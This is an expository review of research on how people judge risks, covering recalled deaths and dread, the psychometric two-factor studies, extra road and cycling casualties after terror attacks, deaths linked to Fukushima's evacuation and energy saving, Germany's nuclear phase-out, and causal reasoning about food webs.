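Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012), in *How Do People Judge Risks*, compared how well recall and feelings of dread predicted risk judgments in Switzerland. They asked 33 students which of two cancers killed more people, for all 276 pairs of 24 cancers. The students also reported how many people they had known who died of each cancer, and rated each cancer on the features that make up dread. Where recall and dread both gave a prediction, recall matched 74% of choices and dread 54%, little better than chance. But recall gave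 a prediction for only a quarter of the pairs, because a student in their early twenties has usually known nobody who died of either cancer, so most of the choices must have been based on something else.

The students also said how much the government should spend to prevent one death from each cancer. Dread mattered more here than in their judgments of deaths, and predicted their answers about as well as recall did (62% and 60%). An emotional reaction may therefore influence what people want done about a hazard even if it has little effect on their estimate of how many people it kills.

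In a second study, which used the original 41 causes, researchers also asked 85 students about deaths they remembered from news, films and novels. These media deaths had a negligible effect on the students' estimates after the researchers controlled for dread and for deaths among acquaintances. For example, the students remembered an average of 126 flood deaths from the media and almost none among people they knew. Their median estimate for Switzerland was 15 flood deaths a year, and the true figure was zero. They evidently did not treat the flood victims they had heard about as a sample of Swiss deaths.

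Road accidents are harder to interpret. The Swiss students, like the Germans, overestimated road deaths relative to falls, but they also remembered more road deaths both from the media and among acquaintances.

### Does drama still matter?

The 1978 conclusions about vivid causes were based on which points lay above the curve, without a statistical test. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, tested them statistically using the original data together with the German and Swiss sets. He sorted the causes into dramatic ones, such as homicide and floods, and undramatic ones, such as diabetes and stroke, and compared each cause's rank by actual deaths with its rank by media coverage and by people's estimates.

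In all three data sets, the media gave dramatic causes more prominence than their death tolls justified. People's estimates showed the same bias only in the 1978 set, where the data were about eight times as likely if drama affected the estimates as if it did not. In the German and Swiss sets, the data were between four and five times as likely if drama had no effect. Deaths among acquaintances predicted people's estimates in all three sets.

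Pachur took some of his categories from the 1978 paper's list of overestimated causes, which made an effect in that data set easier to find. To avoid this problem, he also had 250 Americans rate how dramatic each cause was, and these ratings gave the same pattern. His use of rankings, by contrast, can miss errors of size, because people can double their estimate for a cause without changing its place on the list.

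Pachur also looked at eight more sets of estimates, for which nobody had measured media coverage. Across all 11 sets, the drama ratings showed a small effect in the expected direction, but the evidence was inconclusive and leaned towards no effect. A slight tendency to overrate dramatic deaths could therefore be real. The stronger claim, that people's estimates closely follow news coverage, has little support beyond the data from Oregon students in the 1970s. Pachur's result concerns death counts, so the news may still affect how afraid people are and which hazards they want governments to deal with.

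### Causes that are not on the list

None of these researchers asked about deaths from fossil fuels or warming, so any conclusion about such deaths is an inference from the design of the studies. Lichtenstein and colleagues took their causes from yearly death statistics, which generally record a cause close to the death itself. The list includes motor vehicles because of crashes, and no item covers exhaust. It includes "excess cold" but not excess heat. If someone's heart fails in a heatwave that fossil fuels have made hotter, the death will often be counted as heart disease.

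Statistics can leave out direct causes too. The American death records that Our World in Data used have no figure for terrorism, so the researchers took one from a separate index. They could do so because a terrorist attack has a date and its victims can be counted, unlike the victims of warming.

If people estimate death tolls by recalling acquaintances who died of each cause, they will count few or no deaths from warming, even if it killed someone they knew. More news about climate change might then do little to raise their estimates. If headlines matter more than Pachur's analysis suggests, reports that link a heatwave to fossil fuels could give people examples to recall.

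People can learn what causes a harm even when they have few examples to count. Most people now know that smoking causes lung cancer, although the 41 causes include only diseases that smoking can bring on, such as lung cancer and emphysema, and not cigarettes themselves. The availability heuristic also concerns how common something is, which is a different question from what caused it. All 41 causes are direct, so the estimates cannot show whether a longer causal chain makes a harm seem smaller. Students badly underestimated deaths from diabetes and heart disease, which are slow and undramatic, but the harm from each happens inside one person's body.

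## Ratings of 30 hazards and the role of dread

The Swiss students' dread of a cancer predicted how much they wanted the government to spend on it better than it predicted how many people they thought it killed. In the late 1970s, some of the psychologists who worked on the American study of 41 causes of death had already tried to measure what makes a hazard seem risky besides its death toll. In their method, the psychometric paradigm, people rate many hazards on many scales, and researchers look for a few factors that explain the ratings.

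### Nine questions about each hazard

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues published the founding study in 1978. In it, 76 members of the League of Women Voters and their husbands rated 30 activities and technologies, including vaccinations, spray cans, motor vehicles and nuclear power. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013, using the same list and nearly the same wording.

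Participants first judged either the risks or the benefits of each item to society. Those who judged risk ranked the 30 items by the chance of dying, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a score of 20 meant twice the risk of a score of 10. Everyone then said whether the present risk of each item was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the item would have to be.

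Finally, participants rated every item on nine seven-point scales. They said whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether death comes at once or later, how well the people exposed know the risk, how well science knows it, and whether skill or care can avert it. They also said whether it is new, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people live with it calmly or dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal. These are some of the average ratings from 2013:

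| Rating | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles | Electric power | X-rays | Smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk (lowest-ranked item = 10) | 64 | 50 | 33 | 20 | 56 |
| Involuntary (1 to 7) | 5.1 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Delayed | 4.4 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 3.6 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Controllable | 2.2 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Kills many at once | 6.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
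| Dreaded | 5.3 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Fatal | 5.7 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 5.1 |

Smoking harms people after decades, yet participants rated it slightly riskier than motor vehicles, so a long delay does not always make a hazard seem small. Electric power and motor vehicles, which account for much of the world's fossil-fuel use, evoked equally little dread, but participants were probably not thinking of fuel. The instructions gave electrocution and the dangers of coal mining as examples of the risks of electricity, and listed drivers, passengers, cyclists and pedestrians as those at risk from motor vehicles, without mentioning smoke or exhaust.

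Such omissions can affect people's estimates. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which students estimated why cars fail to start. One group saw a diagram with six kinds of fault and attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". A second group, whose diagram left out three of the six, should have attributed about 47% to other problems to be consistent with the first, but its estimate was only about twice as high. Professional mechanics did almost as badly. People who rate the danger of cars with a list of crash victims in front of them may likewise give little thought to exhaust.

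### From nine ratings to two factors

The nine scales overlap. In 2013, for example, participants generally thought that people knew less about the risks of newer hazards, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.86. Factor analysis uses such overlaps to summarise the average ratings, which here form a table of 30 hazards by nine scales. It finds the weighted combination of scales that captures as much as possible of the differences between hazards, then a second combination, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the rest. Researchers name each combination, or factor, after the scales that count most towards it.

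Two factors accounted for 80% of the differences in the ratings in 1978 and 84% in 2013. In the later study, a third factor would have added only 6%. One of the two factors in 2013 was unknown risk, which combined delayed harm, novelty and poor understanding by both the public and scientists. The other was dread, in which gut fear, lack of control and mass deaths counted most.

The division was less clear in 1978. Gut fear counted about equally towards both factors, and only the likelihood that a mishap would be fatal belonged clearly to the factor researchers now call dread. Fischhoff's group called their factors technological risk and severity. Later studies by the same group gave results more like those of 2013. With so few hazards and participants, some of the change could be due to chance.

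In 2013, dread and unknown risk together accounted for 60% of the differences in average perceived risk among the 30 hazards. Perceived risk rose with dread but fell with unknown risk, the factor for novel and poorly understood hazards. The second result fits the idea that people underrate slow and obscure harms such as those from fossil fuels. When Fox-Glassman and Weber put all nine scales into one analysis, however, delay made no detectable difference, though thirty hazards are too few to separate the effects of nine overlapping scales.

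People ranked the 30 hazards in much the same order in both years, with a correlation of 0.83, but the ratings of some hazards shifted on the two factors. Nuclear power was an outlier on both factors in 1978, but by 2013 it ranked only tenth on unknown risk. Ratings of spray cans shifted the most towards killing people one at a time rather than many at once. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that this followed the 1987 treaty restricting chemicals that destroy ozone. If so, the League members in 1978 were counting harm done through the upper atmosphere, which means an indirect effect can influence how people rate an ordinary product.

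Paul Slovic made the two factors famous in *Perception of risk* (1987) with a map of 81 hazards that plotted dread on one axis and unknown risk on the other. Nuclear reactor accidents were high on both. Car accidents were well known and somewhat dreaded. Fossil fuels and pollution from coal burning were near the middle of both axes. The entry for car exhaust was about carbon monoxide, which poisons people directly. People thus regarded fossil fuels as neither especially dreadful nor especially mysterious, but the map doesn't show how they saw the link to the climate.

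### A disastrous year

Yearly death tolls cannot explain the high ratings of nuclear power. In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic's group compared ratings with estimates of yearly deaths for 25 of the 30 items. Experts' ratings matched these estimates so closely that the researchers thought experts were equating risk with yearly deaths. The ratings of League members and students matched them only moderately. Both groups rated nuclear power the riskiest item, while members of a business club ranked it eighth and the experts much lower. The experts rated electric power as riskier than the lay groups did.

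The researchers then asked how much higher the death toll would be in a disastrous year. For nuclear power, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The main official study of reactor safety had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, and that the odds against such an accident in any year were two million to one. The respondents' estimates are not strictly comparable with the study's, because prompt deaths exclude cancers that develop years later. A government committee that reviewed the study was certain that the study had understated its margins of error.

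Fear of disaster explained much or all of the gap between nuclear power's death toll and its perceived risk, but it mattered little for most other hazards. Ratings of dread and deadliness, combined with people's own estimates of deaths in ordinary and disastrous years, predicted the average ratings of League members and students almost perfectly. None of the nine scales predicted the experts' ratings.

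People fear nuclear power but tend to underestimate the risks of diagnostic X-rays, so radiation alone does not explain the fear. Slovic and colleagues suggest that people associate nuclear power with nuclear weapons. They also doubt that information would reassure the public. When an engineer lists the ways buried waste could escape and explains why each is improbable, listeners may think they had not realised so many things could go wrong. By the same reasoning, a detailed account of how petrol harms the climate might make the harm easier to imagine, and so more alarming.

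### Deaths per unit of electricity

Slovic's group had only uncertain estimates of deaths from power stations. Later estimates are better, though they also depend on models. In a 2007 *Lancet* paper, Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated European deaths per terawatt-hour, which is roughly the electricity that 150,000 Europeans use in a year. They attributed about 25 deaths to air pollution from coal, 18 to oil and 3 to gas, though the true figures could be about four times higher or lower. For nuclear power, they estimated about 0.07 deaths, including those from accidents and illness among workers.

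Fine particles, which damage the heart and lungs, cause most of the deaths from fossil fuels. Like climate harm, these deaths can't be tied to a particular date or to identifiable victims, and they happen when the power station is working normally. The causal chain is much shorter than for climate harm, however, and most of the harm comes within years. The figures reflect European plants of the early 2000s. Deaths per unit are lower for plants with better filters and higher for plants without them. None of the estimates includes deaths from warming.

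The figure for nuclear power depends partly on the disputed effects of low doses of radiation. Regulators generally assume that the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, with no safe threshold, so tiny doses to millions of people add up to many deaths. Some scientists think that cells repair most of the damage from low doses and that this method predicts deaths that will never happen. Others think it underestimates the number of deaths.

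Estimates of the deaths caused by the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident vary widely. A group led by the World Health Organization estimated that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people would eventually die because of it, while Greenpeace, an environmental organisation that opposes nuclear power, put the toll across a much larger population at 93,000. The world's reactors have produced about 100,000 terawatt-hours, so even Greenpeace's figure adds about one death per terawatt-hour. This is within the range for gas and far below the lowest estimate for coal, which is about six.

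The public's fears were nearly the reverse of the harm, as measured by past deaths. Many people who feared nuclear power were thinking of how bad a future accident could be, which past deaths do not show. But coal also kills many people, without a disaster to draw attention to it.

People can overlook a steady toll because each contribution to it is so small. Slovic and colleagues use seat belts as an example. A fatal accident happened about once in every 3.5 million car trips, so not buckling up for a single trip looked reasonable. Over 50 years of driving, the chance of dying was about 1% and the chance of at least one disabling injury was 33%. In a pilot study, people who considered the lifetime risk were more favourable to seat belts than those who considered a single trip. The researchers did not know whether this would change how often people wore them.

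### Does climate change fail to alarm?

Climate change was not among the 30 hazards. Elke Weber, who later worked on the replication, argued in 2006 that it alarms people too little because it evokes little dread. In her account, people learn about dangers either from experience or from descriptions such as graphs and forecasts. Experience produces stronger feelings, which prompt people to act. Most people in rich countries knew of global warming only from descriptions of gradual changes that lay mostly in the future, so they could understand the danger without feeling alarmed.

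Newer ratings fit this account poorly. For *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge* (2024), Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues asked 1,070 people in 2022 to rate 33 hazards on seven-point scales. About 42% were online workers in the United States, and the rest were students at German and Dutch universities. Climate change had the highest average rating for risk to the participants' own country, ahead of nuclear weapons, smoking and handguns.

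| Average rating (1 to 7) | Climate change | Nuclear power | Automobile travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to own country | 6.0 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Own knowledge of risks and benefits | 5.5 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| How often they personally encounter it | 5.0 | 1.9 | 5.7 |
| Confidence in the authorities | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Personal control (4 = the right amount) | 2.0 | 2.1 | 3.5 |

Participants said they encountered climate change often, even though a separate question covered information from the news and conversations. Weber's premise that people know climate change only from description may have been truer in 2006 than it is now. The sample had a mean age under 27 and was about two thirds female, so the ranking may differ in the general population. Still, surveys of the general population in the United States and Europe show widespread concern about climate change.

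Weber's argument is about gut feeling, however, and people can rate a risk as serious without feeling afraid. Most Americans rarely or never discuss global warming with family and friends, which fits with sincere concern that doesn't feel pressing. Weber's argument also implies that experience should raise concern, and in the World Risk Poll, people harmed by severe weather were more concerned about the climate.

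The ratings do not support the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which people take accidents more seriously than climate harm, but they are compatible with a narrower version. Participants rated climate change and automobile travel, one of its causes, as separate items. They gave climate change almost the highest possible rating and automobile travel a middling one. They may have judged car travel mainly by its crashes, as the 1978 instructions encouraged, or they may have reasoned that cars cause only part of the warming.

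### Averages and individuals

Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, objected that dread and unknown risk explain average ratings much better than individual ones. When he analyzed individual ratings, the factors explained only about a fifth of the differences. Averaging cancels out disagreements between people, so a pattern can be strong in the averages even when it is weak in most people's own ratings.

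The newer data show how much people disagree about risk. Among the 33 people who judged risk in 2013, the rankings of a typical pair had a correlation of about 0.35. In the 2022 data, differences between hazards accounted for 29% of the variation in individual risk ratings. Another 16% came from some people giving higher ratings overall than others. The remaining 55% came from disagreements about particular hazards and from inconsistency in people's answers.

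Fixed properties of a hazard, such as the number of steps in its causal chain or its yearly death toll, are the same for everyone, so they could account for no more than 29% of the variation in those ratings. Beliefs about the hazard can differ from person to person and might explain more.

### What people get in return

The two factors do not include benefits. In both 1978 and 2013, people's average ratings of an item's risk were almost unrelated to their ratings of its benefit. Electric power had the highest benefit score in 2013, at 86, and a risk score of 33. People also found the risks more acceptable in 2013, when they wanted the item to be safer in 26% of their judgements, compared with half in 1978.

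The individual figures are erratic, however. The participants in 2013 who had judged risk wanted motor vehicles to be about eight times safer, nuclear power 2.5 times safer, and skiing 12 times safer, although they did not think skiing very risky. They found handguns, the riskiest item on the list, acceptable roughly as they were.

British researchers have since included benefits among the ratings. In their first study, 973 people rated products from a list of 54, such as irons and electric scooters, on 11 characteristics. Three factors (benefits, dread and individual responsibility) accounted for 93% of the differences between average ratings. The researchers then defined risk tolerance as a product's benefits score minus its dread score. By this measure, people tolerated irons and musical greeting cards about equally, because irons are more dangerous but also more useful.

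A second study recruited 3,360 people. Participants rated a product, learned that it had harmed someone, and rated it again. Tolerance fell after the news. It was lower when the product had broken safety rules than when the user had caused the harm, and lower when the victim was a friend than when it was a stranger. The researchers did not test fuels, but petrol would have none of the features that reduced tolerance. It is useful, it does damage even when it meets every product standard, and its climate victims are almost always strangers nobody can identify.

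### Trust as a substitute for knowledge

Few people can check a reactor's safety or the warming effect of carbon dioxide for themselves. One theory is that people who feel they know little about a hazard rely instead on their trust in the authorities. In 2000, Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich reported evidence for this from 90 students who rated 25 hazards. Students with more trust in the authorities saw less risk, but only for hazards they felt they knew little about.

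Pauer and colleagues tested this theory with their 33 hazards and registered their main analysis in advance. They found a small effect in the opposite direction. For each standard deviation increase in trust, perceived risk was 0.15 standard deviations lower among people who felt they knew little about a hazard and 0.18 lower among those who felt they knew a lot. They found the same effect with only the original 25 hazards. The difference is too small to matter in practice, but with more than 35,000 ratings the study would very probably have detected the original pattern if it were still there. The first result may have been due to the small sample, or people may have changed since the internet made information about hazards easier to find.

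The researchers then looked for other explanations in an exploratory analysis that they had not specified in advance. Trust was slightly more closely related to perceived risk among people who felt they lacked control over a hazard (0.13) than among those who felt they had more control (0.10).

Climate change had the lowest trust rating of all 33 hazards and the highest risk rating. Distrust may lead people to see more danger, or people who see a grave danger may conclude that the authorities are failing to deal with it. The trust question was about the authorities that regulate each hazard and did not mention scientists, on whom people rely when they accept on trust that petrol warms the planet.

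## Flights avoided after 11 September and reactors closed after Fukushima

People sometimes avoid something they dread by doing something else that is also dangerous. Risk analysts call the new danger a countervailing risk, and the standard treatment of the idea is John Graham and Jonathan Wiener's 1995 book *Risk versus Risk*. A precaution makes people safer overall only if it prevents more harm than it causes, so judging it requires an estimate of both. The harm it causes is often harder to see, because it comes about through other people's decisions and can look like ordinary misfortune.

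### Counting the extra road deaths

On 11 September 2001, hijackers crashed four airliners in the United States, killing nearly 3,000 people, 256 of them aboard the planes. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, argued that the attacks also killed many people indirectly, because Americans dreaded another hijacking and flew less, and some of those who drove instead died on the road.

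Driving is much more dangerous than flying. Gigerenzer cites an estimate that driving 12 miles carries about the same risk of death as a nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles. By that estimate, flying would have had to become about 50 times more dangerous before driving 600 miles instead was the safer choice.

After the 11 September attacks, passenger miles on US airlines fell by 20% in October 2001, 17% in November and 12% in December, compared with the same months of 2000. Nobody recorded how many people drove instead of flying, so Gigerenzer looked for a sudden rise in road traffic, especially on rural interstate highways, which carry much of the long-distance driving.

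| Period | Growth in miles driven on all roads, compared with a year earlier | Growth on rural interstates |
|---|---|---|
| January to August 2001 | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| October to December 2001 | 2.8% | 5.2% |
| January to March 2002 | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| April to September 2002 | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| October 2002 to March 2003 | 0.5% | −0.2% |

The jump in traffic on rural interstates in the first three months after the attacks fits well with the theory that people drove instead of flying. From April 2002, however, traffic grew more slowly there than on other roads, which is hard to explain by people avoiding flights.

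Gigerenzer estimated the deaths by comparing fatal crashes after the attacks with the average for each calendar month from 1996 to 2000. Monthly counts had been stable in those years, with the largest deviation from a month's average typically about 115 crashes out of 2,500 to 3,500. The first eight months of 2001 had about nine more crashes a month than average, so he added nine to the expected figure for each later month. Fatal crashes exceeded the expected number by 317 from October to December 2001 and by 1,188 from January to September 2002, a total of 1,505. At an average of 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that gives 1,595 deaths, about six times the number who died aboard the planes.

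The excess was about 125 crashes a month. In a single month that would be barely outside the usual variation, but the number of crashes was above the baseline in all 12 months and then returned to normal, as traffic did.

### Other baselines, other totals

The estimate of extra road deaths depends on how many would be expected in a normal year. Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan projected road deaths from the trends of 2000 and early 2001, and found 1,018 more than expected in the last three months of 2001, according to the University of Michigan's *Roadway deaths up after 9/11 due largely to local driving* (2004). Gigerenzer's method gives about 340 for the same months.

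Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon of Cornell University estimated the additional road deaths after 11 September, controlling for time trends, weather and road conditions. An early version attributed 1,200 deaths to people driving instead of flying (The Cornell Daily Sun, 2005). Their final estimate, published in 2009, was 327 deaths a month in late 2001 and as many as 2,300 in total. Additional driving could explain only about 185 of the 327 monthly deaths.

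The location of the deaths is also a reason to doubt that a simple switch from planes to cars explains the increase. Sivak and Flannagan found that 45% of the increase occurred on local roads, and that pedestrians and cyclists accounted for a disproportionate share of it. Traffic on rural interstates was 4% higher than expected, but deaths there were only 1% higher.

In 2009, Jenny Su, Alexander Rothman and colleagues rejected the claim that Americans had switched from flying to driving after the attacks. As Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019) summarise the argument in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*, driving had grown by about 2.9% a year on average since 1970, so the growth after the attacks was normal and the slow months before them were the exception. Su's group found no significant national rise in driving or road deaths. In the Northeast, the region closest to the New York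 attacks, they found more road deaths and more fatal accidents in which police cited a driver for alcohol or drugs. They concluded that stress had made people drive worse.

The stress explanation has some independent support. In Israel, Guy Stecklov and Joshua Goldstein found that fatal road accidents rose by about 35% three days after terrorist attacks. If stress caused the extra American road deaths after 11 September, they were still an indirect effect of the attacks. But they were not a countervailing risk, because they did not result from people driving to avoid flying, and telling people how safe flying is would not have prevented them.

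Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 with data from each of the 50 states and Washington, D.C. They pointed out that Su's test of national mileage used only nine monthly figures, so it had less than a one in four chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Su's group had measured. In the state data, people drove 27 miles more per month in late 2001 than a year earlier. The average yearly rise over the previous five years had been 10 miles.

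After 11 September, driving rose more in states closer to New York, and more still in states with many miles of highway per inhabitant. Deaths rose most where driving rose most. The toll therefore depended on how convenient it was to drive as well as on fear. But more driving cannot explain why deaths per mile driven also rose, by 4% nationally and 11% in the Northeast. Additional driving most plausibly accounts for only part of the extra deaths, perhaps half.

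None of these researchers could observe individual travellers. A critique with the same title as Gigerenzer's first paper on the subject, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, says they committed the ecological fallacy of drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for whole populations. National totals can show that flying fell while road deaths rose, but not that the people who died would otherwise have flown.

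### Madrid and London

The bombing of commuter trains in Madrid on 11 March 2004, which killed 191 people, allows a partial comparison with 11 September. *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* (López-Rousseau, 2005) found that Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but that highway traffic and fatal highway accidents also fell. López-Rousseau suggested that Spain had less of a car culture than the United States, and that decades of terrorism had made Spaniards less alarmed by a single attack. However, the train data covered long-distance services, not the commuter trains that were bombed. Passenger numbers on Madrid's commuter trains did not recover until September, and nobody has shown how the missing passengers travelled in the meantime.

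Ayton and colleagues studied London, where bombs on three Underground trains and a bus killed 52 people on 7 July 2005. They used trends from earlier years to predict the number of journeys and casualties for each part of 2005. After the attacks, people made 7.1% fewer Underground journeys and 10.6% more bicycle journeys than predicted. In the second half of the year, 214 more cyclists (15.4%) were killed or injured than predicted. Car casualties did not rise, which makes sense because only 11% of people working in central London drove to work, and drivers paid £8 a day to enter it.

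For each trip, cycling in London was about 16 times as deadly as the Underground, so people who switched to avoid an attack took on another risk. The figure of 214 includes injuries, so it is not comparable with the American deaths. The evidence from the three cities suggests that people reliably avoid the target of a frightening attack, but that the indirect harm depends on the alternatives available.

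The people who died on American roads or fell off bicycles in London were victims of ordinary accidents. Each death was plainly visible, yet Gigerenzer wrote that the possibility of a wider toll had gone almost unnoticed. People missed the earlier event that had indirectly led to the accidents. This supports a narrow version of the hypothesis about accidents and fossil fuels, that people can fail to connect even a sudden, violent harm with its indirect cause.

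### Evacuation, cold and heat in Japan

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami killed about 18,000 people in Japan and cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where three reactors melted down. About 150,000 people left their homes because of the accident, most of them on government orders. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation has found no harm to residents' health that it could attribute directly to radiation. Japan's government has attributed one death to radiation, that of a plant worker who developed lung cancer.

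The evacuation killed far more people. More than 50 hospital patients and nursing-home residents died during the first hurried transfers or soon afterwards, many probably from cold, dehydration or a lack of medical care. Shuhei Nomura and colleagues followed 715 residents of five nursing homes and found that their death rate was about 2.7 times as high after the disaster as before. The increase varied greatly between homes, and one home had no increase, so better-planned evacuations could probably have saved many people.

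Fukushima Prefecture has recognised more than 2,300 "disaster-related deaths", a higher number than the earthquake and tsunami killed directly there. Families apply for condolence money, and local panels that include doctors and lawyers decide whether the disaster contributed to the death. Some of the victims had fled the tsunami rather than radiation, and the panels' decisions involve judgement. But unlike the American road deaths, each of these deaths has an identified victim and an official cause. Institutions can make indirect harm visible when they have a reason to trace it.

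The accident also affected people far from the plant. Nuclear power had supplied more than a quarter of Japan's electricity. One by one, the other reactors shut down for inspection and stayed shut, and by May 2012 none was running. Power companies burned imported gas, oil and coal instead, which cost more, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions.

Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi (2021) used regional differences in electricity price rises to estimate how the higher prices affected people's health. Prices generally rose more in regions that had relied more on nuclear power. The researchers examined how mortality in 21 large cities changed as prices rose, taking account of the weather. People used less electricity when it cost more, and more of them died in very cold weather. The researchers estimated that the higher prices caused about 1,280 deaths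 in these cities from 2011 to 2014. The cities held 28% of Japan's population, so if the effect was the same elsewhere, the national figure would be about 4,600.

The government also asked people to use less electricity in summer. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) compared regions and years with different saving targets and found that the campaigns increased mortality, especially on extremely hot days, mainly because people used less air conditioning. Price explained less than half of the saving, so people were largely responding to the appeal itself. Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, gives the paper's estimate as 7,710 premature deaths a year between 2011 and 2015, mostly among older people.

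Over five years, that would be almost 39,000 deaths, about twice the toll of the earthquake and tsunami. Official statistics show far fewer deaths from heatstroke, about 1,700 in the very hot summer of 2010, but they miss many heat deaths. The estimated size of the effect therefore depends heavily on how well the regions with lower targets represent what would have happened without the campaigns, though its direction is much less doubtful.

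### Coal in place of reactors in Germany

In Germany, where the Fukushima accident caused no physical damage, the government closed eight of the country's 17 reactors in 2011 and set a 2022 deadline for closing the rest. It could close so many at once because Germany trades a lot of electricity with its neighbours, as *Green governments* (2020) points out.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used machine learning and hourly power plant data to predict how much each plant would have produced if the reactors had kept running, then compared this with its actual output. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, and burning more coal increased air pollution.

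The first version of their study put the increase at 1,100 deaths a year, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020). A rough check gives a similar number. German reactors produced about 40 terawatt-hours less in 2012 than in 2010. Coal power in Europe causes an estimated 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, so replacing all of that output with coal would cause about 1,000 deaths a year.

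To compare these deaths with the benefits of closing reactors, the researchers expressed both in money. In the first version, they estimated the cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths. That implies a value of at least $7.6 million per death. In the 2022 article, Jarvis and colleagues lowered the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, but still concluded that the phase-out was worth its cost only to someone who greatly overestimated the risk or cost of a nuclear accident.

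In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at 21.5 trillion yen, then about €180 billion. For accidents to cost as much as the phase-out, the German reactors would have needed to have one of that size every 22 to 60 years. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years and had two accidents on that scale, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors would have one about every 700 years.

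This comparison is not conclusive, because two accidents are too few to establish a reliable rate and money is a poor measure of losing one's home town. People may also reasonably want to avoid a catastrophe more than its average yearly cost would justify. But even without counting the warming from the additional coal, closing the reactors would have to be worth more than ten times its calculated safety benefit to break even.

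### How much of the harm came from dread?

Fear was only one reason Americans flew less. Blalock told The Cornell Daily Sun that the inconvenience of security checks put some people off. A traveller who drives to avoid a two-hour queue isn't acting on dread, although the officials who introduced the checks may have been responding to public dread. Airlines also cut flights, and the country was already in recession.

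The tsunami had exposed a real weakness in how reactors were protected, so the Japanese government had reason to inspect its other reactors. Public fear therefore cannot account for the first shutdowns. It probably mattered more later, when local opposition and court cases helped keep reactors closed for years. The government also ordered the evacuation, at a time when the reactors were still releasing radiation and officials had little information and could not know how much worse the accident would get. But they had less reason to keep people away for years once they had measured the radiation.

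How much nuclear power Germany lost because of Fukushima depends on which earlier plan is used for comparison. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had agreed with the power companies in 2000 to phase out nuclear power, and a 2002 law would have closed the last reactor in the early 2020s. Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years in late 2010, then reversed its decision within months of the accident. Germany lost more than a decade of nuclear power compared with the 2010 plan, but compared with the 2002 law, the accident mainly brought forward some closures, and the oldest reactors had little time left under that law.

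Jarvis and colleagues estimated the effect of closing the reactors, so only some of the 1,100 deaths a year can be attributed to the reaction to Fukushima. Dread may still explain much of the rest, since German opposition to nuclear power dates from the 1970s and grew after Chernobyl. But opponents also worried about waste and weapons, and nobody has measured how much each concern contributed.

### Could anyone have foreseen it?

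Soon after the attacks, the psychologist Myers predicted the American road deaths in *Do We Fear the Right Things?*, estimating that if Americans flew 20% less and drove half of those miles instead, about 800 more people would die on the roads in the next year. The prediction needed only public statistics, such as Americans being 37 times more likely to die per mile in a vehicle than on a commercial flight. Myers also calculated that even if terrorists had destroyed 50 more planes that year, each with 60 passengers, flying would still have been safer than driving.

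Individual travellers could have learned that driving was more dangerous than flying, but the additional risk to any one of them was tiny, and survivors would have had no sign that they had taken it. Only someone looking at the whole country could see the additional deaths.

Governments have less excuse because they look at whole countries. Japanese officials knew that heat kills older people, because it had done so the summer before the accident, and they published advice on avoiding heatstroke alongside their appeals to save power. German officials could have consulted estimates of deaths from coal that *The Lancet* published in 2007. They might still have made the same decision, because voters would have blamed them for a reactor accident but probably not for additional deaths from heart disease.

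## Food webs and causal chains in the laboratory

If few people connected the extra road deaths after 11 September with the attacks, it may have been because the causal chain had an additional step, or only because the deaths were scattered and looked ordinary. Psychologists can separate these explanations in a laboratory by inventing a causal chain, deciding how strong its links are, and changing only the number of steps or how they describe the steps.

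### Disturbing a food web

A food web is a set of species linked by what eats what. In *Naive ecology*, White (1997) gave participants a simple model of a food web and asked how they could produce a particular lasting change in it and what various disturbances would do. Participants consistently judged that the effects of a disturbance weaken as they spread from where it began, a pattern White named the dissipation effect. If a disease killed half the rabbits in a wood, for example, someone who reasons this way would expect a large effect on the foxes, a smaller one on the voles that foxes also eat, and very little on the plants that voles eat.

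In three later experiments, White ruled out the explanation that people are less sure about distant species and so give cautious answers. Participants were probably not losing track of the connections either, since the effect was the same with or without a diagram of the web, as White reported in *The dissipation effect* (1999). It was also the same whether the question was about change after one year or after ten.

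A disturbance takes time to travel, so it is reasonable to expect distant species to change less at first. The effect was strongest in judgements about the period soon after a disturbance, but it did not entirely disappear in judgements about much later periods, when the disturbance would have had time to reach the whole web.

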